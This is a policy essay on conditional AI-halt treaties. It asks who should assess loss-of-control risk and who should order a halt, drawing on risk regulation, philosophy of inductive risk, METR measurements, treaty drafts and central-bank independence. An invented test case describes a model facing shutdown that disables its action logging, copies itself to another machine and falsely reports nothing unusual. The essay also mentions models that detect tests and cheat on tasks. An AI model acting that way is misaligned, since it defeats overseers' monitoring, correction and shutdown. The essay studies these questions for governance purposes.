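# Separating Scientific Assessment from the Political Decision to Activate an AI Halt

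## What a conditional AI halt has to decide, and who could decide it

A conditional AI halt is a binding stop to some or all training of the most advanced AI models that takes effect only if someone finds that risk has reached a stated level. Proposals are usually for a treaty in which states agree in advance on what would count as too dangerous, let development continue in the meantime, and promise to stop it if the danger arises. The danger considered here is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

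A treaty that provides for a conditional AI halt has to say who judges the risk and who orders the halt. Judging the risk takes technical knowledge that few ministers have. Ordering a halt would idle very expensive equipment and might shift the balance of power between states, and governments do not usually leave such decisions to scientists. Drafters can give both jobs to one body or separate them, and there are many ways to do either.

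The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies, including his own firm Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Later that month the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. None of this amounts to a halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

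### What would stop, and on what condition

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can carry out a wide variety of tasks. Developers make them in two stages. In initial training, thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts such data well. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks and behaviour. Frontier training means both stages of work on the most capable models of the day, so the models it covers change as the field advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, though extra computing power in initial training still helps. A halt that covered only initial training would therefore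 let developers keep improving models they already had.

Regulators mostly define the frontier by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute appeals to drafters because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so an authority can count them and cut off access to them. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because a large training run may produce a harmless model, and better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, so somebody has to keep revising the threshold. In most of these proposals, the threshold only selects models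 for scrutiny, and someone still has to judge whether any of them is too dangerous to continue.

That judgment needs a definition of loss of control, and there are several. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts for emergency planning, is a demanding one: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has a far looser wording. It includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which, read literally, takes in faults that software developers already see every week. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions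 in research and regulation and found no agreed one. They sort cases instead by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to end:

- *Deviation* means some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* means harm of the greatest severity that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.

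A halt triggered only by the last of these would come too late, since nobody would be left to apply the treaty, and a halt triggered by every deviation would stop training over routine faults. A halt should come before even bounded loss of control. The condition therefore has to be a level of risk, a judgment that a model has come too close to the serious cases. That judgment is partly a forecast, and two competent people may make different forecasts from the same data.

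AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models, have the most practice at collecting such data for governments. The UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada, among others, have set one up, though some now have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, sometimes before the public can use it. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way in late 2024. The UK institute has said that these tests cannot certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

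Only some proposals for stopping frontier AI attach a condition. Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an eventual worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. They want states first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt on demand, and argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want those means. A conditional treaty, such as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, adds a rule for when states must use them. Governments that disagree about the present danger can sign the same text, because it requires little of them until someone finds that the condition holds. Their disagreement resurfaces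 at that point, when a particular company in a particular country stands to lose a model.

### Five steps from a test to a halt

Two terms need separating first. An assessment is a statement by experts of what the evidence shows and how certain it is. A finding is the formal conclusion of an assessment that the treaty names as the condition for a halt. An assessment can run to hundreds of pages and leave a question open. A finding has to come out one way or the other, even where the evidence is thin. With that distinction in place, a halt breaks down into five steps:

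1. Gathering evidence: someone tests models, inspects developers and collects reports of incidents.
2. Issuing a finding: someone weighs the evidence and states whether it meets the treaty's condition.
3. Activating the halt: someone performs the act that brings it into legal force.
4. Enforcing the halt: someone makes developers stop and checks that they have stopped.
5. Lifting the halt: someone decides that training may resume, and on what terms.

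An invented case shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a company is partway through post-training an unreleased model and lets its national AI safety institute test the current version. The testers place the model in a simulated office network and give it a week of routine work and a message that an operator will shut it down that evening. In 14 of 200 runs, the model switches off the program that logs its actions and copies itself to a second machine. In most of those 14, it then reports that nothing unusual happened. The testers delete the copies and write up what they saw.

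At this point nobody has lost control of anything. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by frontier models, distinguishes loss of control from single cases of unsanctioned behaviour in a controlled setting. Loss of control would require a system with both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The 14 runs provide some evidence about propensity but weaker evidence about capability, because a simulated network may be easier to defeat than a real one.

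The institute's report goes to an international panel of scientists, which the treaty charges with finding whether its condition for a halt is met. In this invented version, the condition is a serious risk that a developer could not shut its model down once the model was in use. The panel has to judge whether the 14 runs are evidence of such a risk, which depends on whether the model treated the office as real and whether its behaviour would be the same if the instructions were worded differently. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes of wording can alter evaluation results a good deal. They also cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that makes the panel's job harder. He argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous thing in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous outside the test. After three weeks the panel finds,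 with two members dissenting, that the condition is met.

A council of the treaty's member governments then meets and votes for a 90-day halt to all training above a compute threshold, though it could have voted against one. National regulators order developers to stop their runs and cloud companies to refuse the work. Inspectors from a separate international agency visit data centres so that no state has to trust a rival's claim that it has complied. Near the end of the 90 days, a review board whose members did not sit on the panel or the council hears the company's evidence that it has corrected the behaviour and decides whether training may resume.

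That makes five steps and at least five bodies, though fewer bodies could do the work. One AI safety institute could run the tests and issue the finding, and if the treaty made that finding binding, the institute would also activate the halt. The company's own staff could do the testing. The council could keep the decision to lift the halt. But the steps depend on one another however they are divided. The panel in the example could judge only the tests that the company had let the institute run, so the company had some influence over the finding without a seat on the panel. Today, access for such testing depends largely on developers' consent.

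The rule for lifting a halt can matter as much as the rule for activating it, because it determines what happens if the deciding body deadlocks. A halt that expires after 90 days unless the council renews it would end, while one that lasts until the review board lifts it would continue. The dispute over lifting could also be long, since Barnett and Scher think that the understanding needed to resume frontier development safely might take decades of research.

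### The two main designs

Proposals differ most over how a finding leads to activation. In an assess-only design, experts issue the finding, and governments, or officials answerable to them, decide whether to activate the halt. In the invented case, which followed this design, the council could have accepted the panel's entire finding and still refused the halt because it thought the downsides were too great or expected a state outside the treaty to carry on.

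In an expert-decision design, the expert panel's finding obliges states to halt, and the council does not vote. Governments make their choice earlier, when they ratify the treaty and agree to its condition for a halt. States still enforce the halt, because the panel has no police and no power to close a data centre.

Most real institutions lie somewhere between the two. The International AI Safety Report is close to the assess-only end, or even a little beyond it, because its writers have full discretion over the content, they make no specific policy recommendations, and no halt depends on their conclusions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also leaves decisions to them, but governments agree on every sentence of a report's summary, so officials take part in the assessment too. Closer to the other end, a treaty could provide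 for a presumptive halt, which follows from a finding unless governments vote to stop it. Who decides then depends on whether governments can get enough votes to block the halt.

The choice matters because the two designs can fail in different ways. Governments can ignore a body that only advises, even without rejecting its finding. In the invented case, the council could have asked for another round of tests and let training continue while it waited. A body that decides is harder to ignore, which gives those who stand to lose from its findings a reason to try to weaken or control it. Companies or states may work to get sympathetic people appointed until the body serves the interests it is supposed to check, which students of regulation call capture. The governments that fund it can cut its budget. A state can also refuse the arrangement altogether by declining to sign, withdrawing or disobeying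 a finding. Scholefield and colleagues hold that a treaty would need both the US and China to be effective, so a refusal by either would leave a large part of the world's frontier training outside it.

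## Sorting the questions experts can answer from those they cannot

Before drafters choose between experts and governments, they have to work out what to ask the experts. Testing can show whether a model can copy itself to another machine, but not whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to stop an industry. American regulators faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they had to decide which chemicals cause cancer and what to do about them. Much of the vocabulary of risk regulation comes from the disputes that followed.

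### Assessing a risk and managing it

Scientists, companies and campaigners were attacking the methods of US agencies as well as their rulings by the early 1980s, after bitter fights over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress ordered a study, and a committee of 14 people from universities, industry, government and a trade union wrote the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators often call the Red Book.

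The committee divided regulation into two activities. Risk assessment is the use of facts to describe what a hazard does to people's health. Risk management is the choice of what to do about it, in which officials combine the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. An assessment has up to four steps:

- *Hazard identification*: does the chemical cause the harm at all?
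- *Dose-response assessment*: how does the chance of harm change with the amount of exposure?
- *Exposure assessment*: how much exposure do people get?
- *Risk characterisation*: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The committee thought risk assessment involved policy choices as well as science. Assessors often had to estimate the effects of low doses from data on high ones, which meant picking a mathematical curve. When the data do not settle which curve is right, picking a cautious one is partly a policy choice. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the broader social and economic choices in risk management. It wanted a new independent board to draft guidelines that made these choices in advance, which would make it harder for an agency to switch curves after seeing the result. It wanted all federal agencies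 to adopt the guidelines, but to be able to depart from them when the science justified it.

The committee was much more cautious about institutions. An industry group had proposed a separate science panel, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 638, would also have taken risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies. The committee compared arrangements at four agencies, found no clear advantage in any of them, and rejected moving the assessments themselves to a wholly separate body. It argued that assessors need to know which policies officials are considering, and that officials need to hear directly from assessors how weak the evidence is. It also thought a separate body would be slower to produce what regulators needed. It believed the basic problem was a lack of knowledge about the hazards, which reorganization would not fix.

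The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction, backed by procedure. In its *Recommendations* chapter, it asked agencies to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to have an independent panel of scientists review it. The panel's criticism would not bind the agency. In an emergency, an agency could act first and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

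A treaty drafter should borrow the procedure more readily than the view on institutions. The four agencies worked under one legislature and one set of courts, which could hold them accountable for slanted assessments. Rival states have no such authority above them, and China is unlikely to accept a finding from assessors inside an American regulator, just as the United States is unlikely to accept one from inside a Chinese regulator. But the committee's practical worry still applies to an international panel, because scientists who never speak to the governments they advise may answer a question that nobody has to decide.

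### Whether a finding can be free of values

Thirty years before the Red Book, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave value judgments to others. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the observation that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people would want much more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

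A treaty finding is an acceptance in Rudner's sense. If the panel wrongly finds the condition met, states idle their data centres unnecessarily, and if it wrongly finds the condition unmet, they may lose control of a model. A panel that demands near-certainty before it issues a finding has therefore taken a position on which mistake is worse, even if its members never discuss it.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need different levels of assurance, so no single verdict of "safe" could serve both, but a probability could. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He held that a scientist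 who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, that the reported probability is correct. Jeffrey disagreed, arguing that someone can be 5% confident of something without accepting a further claim about their confidence.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines the judgments scientists make before they have any probability to report. Her main case is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Three groups of pathologists read the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because many of the slides were borderline. Calling the borderline slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than calling them benign. Either policy leads to some errors, and pathologists cannot tell from the slides alone which errors matter more. Their judgments therefore affect any probability later calculated from the counts.

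Evaluations of AI models involve many such borderline cases. The testers in the invented case, who counted 14 bad runs out of 200, would have had to decide whether to include a run in which the copy failed halfway, whether to throw out a run in which the model wrote that it was probably in a test, and how many days to spend looking for instructions that brought out the behaviour. With stricter or looser rules, they might have counted 6 bad runs or 30.

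In later work, Douglas distinguished two roles for values. They may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not substitute for evidence. A tester who fears a halt, for example, may not treat that fear as a reason to think the model is safe. Her argument is consistent with most of Jeffrey's advice, because a panel that reports a probability still leaves the largest value judgment, whether to halt, to somebody else. The panel should also publish the smaller value judgments behind its probability, and the treaty can settle the recurring ones in advance, much as the Red Book's guidelines were meant to do for chemicals.

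Even then the parties may not agree on which judgments are technical. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the scientific committees that advise US regulators. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she argued that officials, advisers and interested groups negotiate the line between science and policy rather than discover it. People tend to call a question scientific when they expect scientists to answer it their way. Under an AI treaty, a government that expected to lose a council vote might insist that the panel should judge how realistic a simulated office was, and its rivals might insist that the panel should not. Jasanoff found that advice tended to survive political challenges best where agencies and their advisers had some room to negotiate the line. This is a reason to put a treaty's division of questions in an annex that the parties can revise.

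### One probability, two decisions

A probability alone cannot settle whether to halt. Suppose a halt always causes a loss C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The expected loss from carrying on is *p* × L, so a halt is worthwhile when *p* × L is greater than C, or when *p* is greater than C/L.

Suppose that experts report a probability of 5% to two governments. Country A regards the loss as 100 times as bad as the halt (C = 1, L = 100), so its threshold is 1%. It halts, because carrying on has an expected loss of 5 and halting a loss of 1. Country B regards the loss as only 10 times as bad (C = 1, L = 10), so its threshold is 10%. It carries on, because its expected loss from doing so is only 0.5. Both accept the same science, but Country B may have more AI companies to idle, or give less weight to people not yet born. Further tests would lead them to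 the same decision only if they moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

If the panel had reported "dangerous" or "not dangerous" instead of 5%, it would have had to apply its own threshold, and so would have sided with one country against the other. If the countries wrote a threshold into the treaty, they would have to agree on a single number, and one of them might still have to act against its own calculation when the estimate fell between 1% and 10%. But they would be making that concession themselves, before they knew whose model was at stake.

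Real cases are more complicated, and this affects who should sit on the panel. A halt may not work, for instance because a state outside the treaty keeps training. If it prevents the loss only with probability *e*, the threshold rises to C/(*e* × L). With a 50% chance of success, Country A's threshold doubles to 2% and Country B's to 20%. With a 10% chance, Country A's threshold is 10%, so it too would decide against a halt at an estimated risk of 5%. Whether outside states would keep training is a factual question, but people who test AI models have no special knowledge of it, nor are they the right people to estimate what a halt would cost. Experts may also give a range such as 0.5% to 15%, which contains both countries' original thresholds. A government must then choose between acting on the middle of the range and acting on the top, which is again a judgment about which mistake is worse.

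### Drafting a trigger

The treaty's wording determines how much of this judgment the experts make. Here are three invented triggers, each with its factual and value parts marked.

| Draft wording: "A halt takes effect if ..." | Factual part | Value part, and who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "... a model, in at least 10 of 100 runs under the conditions in Annex A, copies itself to an outside machine and keeps the copy running for 24 hours without human help." | Whether the model did this, and how often | Whether this ability justifies a halt, and why 10 runs and 24 hours. Negotiators settle it before signing. |
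| "... the panel's median estimate of the chance of bounded loss of control within 12 months is above 3%." | How likely the event is | Why 3% and 12 months, and how much damage counts as "bounded". Negotiators settle it before signing. |
| "... the panel finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk of loss of control." | How large the risk is | How much risk is acceptable. The panel settles it after seeing the evidence. |

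The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if risks are "unacceptable". Experts would have to make a value judgment to decide whether a risk meets that condition. The condition in the invented case, a "serious" risk that a developer could not shut its model down, has the same fault. Such words are still useful because they cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the treaty was signed, and because states can often agree on them when they cannot agree on a number.

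The copying trigger depends least on the experts' values. Testers still have to make the borderline calls that Douglas described, but Annex A can settle many of them. However, the test may not track the danger, because a developer could train its model to fail this one task, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion from Luca Righetti that would help. He suggests starting from a result that would plainly persuade policymakers and the public to pause development, and working backwards to a practical test. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon.

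With the 3% trigger, the panel estimates exactly what governments care about, but nobody can check the estimate, because an estimate of 4% may have been right even if nothing goes wrong.

A drafter also has to say what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, a choice that is easy to overlook because it looks procedural. All three drafts put the burden of proof on whoever wants a halt. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would instead require developers to give affirmative evidence that their models are safe. Ambiguous test results would then stop a model that the three drafts would let through. The burden of proof plays the same role here as the threshold in the C/L example, and governments ought to set it for the same reason.

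The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy shows how much judgment a numerical trigger can still require. Under the policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power. Anthropic told investors in autumn 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, thought Anthropic had already met it.

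She based that on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by colleagues to which she did not contribute. It found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. That may not be the comparison in the policy, because the year before may not have been the fastest earlier period. METR also judged that AI automation was probably the main reason for the continuing speed, but outsiders could not check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted material was itself open to several plausible interpretations. The question of a doubling therefore left room for dispute over the starting point, the cause and the word "plausibly", even though it sounds like a matter of measurement. A treaty could easily define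 the starting point, but it would have to grant a right of access to the evidence to do much about the rest.

### How much experts can measure now

METR also produces the best-known measurements of what AI models can do. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks, which any treaty deadline would have to allow for.

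METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Experts can therefore answer the question "can this model complete task X under conditions Y?" for many tasks that would take a person a day or more.

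Experts are less able to give a reliable number for a model's general ability, which a treaty limiting time horizons would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, so nobody could have said whether the model exceeded a 24-hour limit. METR's older tasks were too easy to separate the best models, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours on them were unreliable. The newer tasks extend the range, but the human completion times used to set the scale are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of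 that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

The rate of improvement is much firmer, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the same reanalysis. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, reports that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could therefore double quickly over one stretch without an equally large gain in ability, which is a problem for a halt tied to the speed of progress.

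Test scores also may not carry over to ordinary work, where tasks are less neatly defined. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use. The test-based estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success. For a treaty, the size of the gap matters more than who is right about its cause, because a trigger based on test tasks could be met long before a model has the same ability in ordinary work.

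Tasks that call for judgment are even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although newer models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Taking control from people and keeping it would probably require a lot of this judgment, so the abilities that matter most for the treaty may be among those that experts measure worst.

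All of these measurements concern what a model can do. To estimate the probability of loss of control from them, a panel would need something like the Red Book's dose-response step, relating a model's capability to the likelihood that people lose control of it. Toxicologists can get part of a dose-response curve from animal studies, but nobody has an equivalent for AI, because the severe cases have not happened and no experiment could safely produce them.

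Experts accordingly disagree far more about the size of the risk than about test results. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement over both how likely loss of control is and how soon it might come. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 forecasting tournament on a related question, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate, with prizes for good arguments, did little to narrow the gap. The forecasts are old and concern only the worst outcome, over a much longer period than a treaty would use, but a gap of that size would be enough to change a decision. Country A, with its threshold of 1%, would halt if it used the specialists' estimate and continue training if it used the superforecasters',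 so whoever chose the panel's members could determine the outcome.

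## Letting experts decide

If the choice of experts can determine the outcome, then in a treaty that lets experts decide, the clauses on appointments and vetoes matter at least as much as the clause that gives the experts their power. Three published texts are detailed enough to check on this point. Each gives a technical body a say in stopping a training run but leaves governments with more control over that body than the word "expert" suggests.

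### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold above which the rules apply, and decide how to count the compute. Public testers, mainly the institutes, would examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes could also ask the developer for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it has kept the risks below a stated level. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, states "should ensure its development is paused". States remain responsible for enforcing the pause. As drafted, the pause covers only that model, so other frontier training would continue.

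The proposal contains two tests. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to act only when the institutes determine that it does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. If results were ambiguous, the institutes could remain unconvinced but have no authority to order anything. That would probably happen often, since nobody can yet certify that a model is safe.

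Scholefield and colleagues want public testers partly because developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. The institutes are independent of the companies, but they belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce. An institute that ruled against a model its government wanted would be defying politicians who can replace its leaders, cut its budget and change its priorities.

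Limits on access would give each government more influence over findings about its own companies. Marta Ziosi and other researchers, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, expect that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, and American officials would supply most of the evidence about American models.

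The proposal also lacks a voting rule for when institutes disagree. If any one institute could trigger a pause, a government could use its own to stop a rival's model. If a pause needed the consent of the developer's home institute, each government could protect its own companies. Under majority voting, the parties would have to agree on who gets a vote. Scholefield and colleagues list seven institutes or similar bodies, in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so four of them could outvote the American one. China had no official national institute when they wrote, though five organisations together did similar work. It would be unlikely to accept a system in which it had no vote.

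### The MIRI drafts

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) oppose waiting for a specific condition before restricting AI training. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and that a dangerous model is much harder to control once trained. Their two treaty drafts would therefore ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and an international agency could order a pause if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This power to pause is a small part of the drafts, but it is the closest they come to a conditional halt.

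*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the agency the power to pause but doesn't say which part of the agency would decide. The agency's experts work in a technical secretariat under a Director-General and have no vote on its 15-state Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the conference of all the parties elects the other ten members. The council appoints and recalls the Director-General by a two-thirds majority and takes most other decisions by simple majority. No state has a veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote on a pause.

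The Director-General may also change the compute limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and this power could work as an expert-decision halt. Lowering the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would outlaw every run that needed approval, without a vote by any government. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would have 24 hours to seek consensus and would then decide by majority.

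MIRI's later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the two leading AI powers much more control. Its Executive Council at first has only two members, the United States and China. Together they appoint the Director-General, who leads a technical body that can order a pause, but either country can veto that body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries must agree in writing before a run that needs approval begins, so either government can prevent it from starting. But once the run is under way, either government can also veto an order to pause it.

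| | Who can require a pause | Who appoints them | Can one government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Each institute's own government | Unclear, because there is no voting rule |
| *Tentative Draft* | An international agency, with no organ named | 15 states choose its Director-General by a two-thirds majority | No state has a veto |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body | The US and China choose its Director-General together | Yes, either can |

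### Why governments might give up the decision

Speed is one reason to let experts decide. If governments argued for three months, AI time horizons would grow by almost 80% in that time at the pace METR measured. Scher and colleagues list rapid decisions by the technical body as a benefit of their design. But the experts would still need time for their tests, and a treaty can also set a deadline for governments, such as the 24 hours in the *Tentative Draft*.

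Experts also understand the evidence better. The people who ran a test know which results were borderline and how hard they looked for bad behaviour, and a summary for ministers can leave much of that out. This is a good reason to leave the factual part of a decision to experts, but not how much risk to accept.

The most interesting reason to let experts decide is credibility. A government may sincerely promise a halt but prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. Companies that foresee this will ignore the promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called such a plan inconsistent, and economists now call the problem *time inconsistency*.

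*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government pays for dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided both the houses and the dams.

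Their main example was inflation. They assumed that unemployment depends on whether inflation surprises people:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here *u* is unemployment, *x* is inflation, *xᵉ* is the inflation people expect, *u\** is the unemployment rate when inflation matches expectations, and λ is a positive number. Unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected.

Suppose that *u\** is 5%, λ is 0.5, and the government wants to minimise x² + 8u, an invented score that counts both inflation and unemployment as bad. If the government keeps a promise of zero inflation that people believe, unemployment is 5% and the score is 40. But once people expect zero, the government can do better by creating 2% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 4% and the score to 36. People who understand this will expect 2% from the start. The government then does best by delivering 2%, because zero inflation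 would raise unemployment to 6% and the score to 48. The result is 2% inflation, 5% unemployment and a score of 44. The government has gained no jobs, and would have had a better score of 40 if it had been unable to break its promise.

A promised halt could fail in the same way. Country A, in the earlier example, would halt when the risk was above 1%. Suppose its AI companies do not believe this. They borrow money, build data centres and persuade other firms to rely on their next models, until a halt would cost six times as much and Country A's threshold has risen to 6%. If experts then report a 5% risk, Country A does not halt, as the companies expected, although it would have halted at that level before they invested.

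Kydland and Prescott described a policymaker who considers the whole future and still makes the choice that leads to a worse result, so short-sightedness is not the cause. They argued for binding rules rather than independent central banks, although other economists later used similar reasoning to support independence. The difference affects what task a treaty should give its experts. A panel that weighed the economic cost of a halt would consider the same data centres as the government and might also decide to carry on. Delegation helps with this problem only if the panel has a narrower task, such as judging whether the risk is above a level that governments chose earlier.

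### Whether independence has worked for inflation

Central banks provide most of the evidence on delegation of this kind. In December 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a study of 155 central banks over 50 years, according to SUFE's *Why central bank independence matters* (2025). The researchers measured a bank's credibility by how close inflation came to its official target. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reported that an average reform between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility by 6% after ten years. The researchers concluded that independence caused the improvement.

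That conclusion is open to doubt. Countries choose when to reform their central banks, and one whose voters are tired of inflation may also control its spending better, so inflation might have fallen without the reform. The ECB, as an independent central bank, also has an interest in the result. *Long run inflation central bank independence matters*, published by SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, describes the evidence on inflation as conflicting and cites a 2023 review that found no complete consensus. The Adam Smith Institute's *Central Bank Independence* notes that Hungary, Bulgaria, Poland and Czechia had high inflation between 2021 and 2023 even though their central banks had fairly high formal independence.

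Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, studied political pressure instead of laws. He used archives to count personal contacts between US presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Presidents meet central bankers for many reasons, so he used Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to help separate pressure from ordinary contact in his statistical model. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024), he estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise the price level by more than 8%. The economy got no benefit from the pressure, as Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts.

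This estimate relies heavily on one president, but it avoids some of the problems of comparing countries with different laws. It suggests that under a treaty, formal independence may do little to protect experts if leaders can still pressure them privately. Although the law did not let Nixon set interest rates, he met Federal Reserve officials 34 times in 1971, according to Maryland Today's *UMD study: presidential pressure on Fed boosts inflation down the road*.

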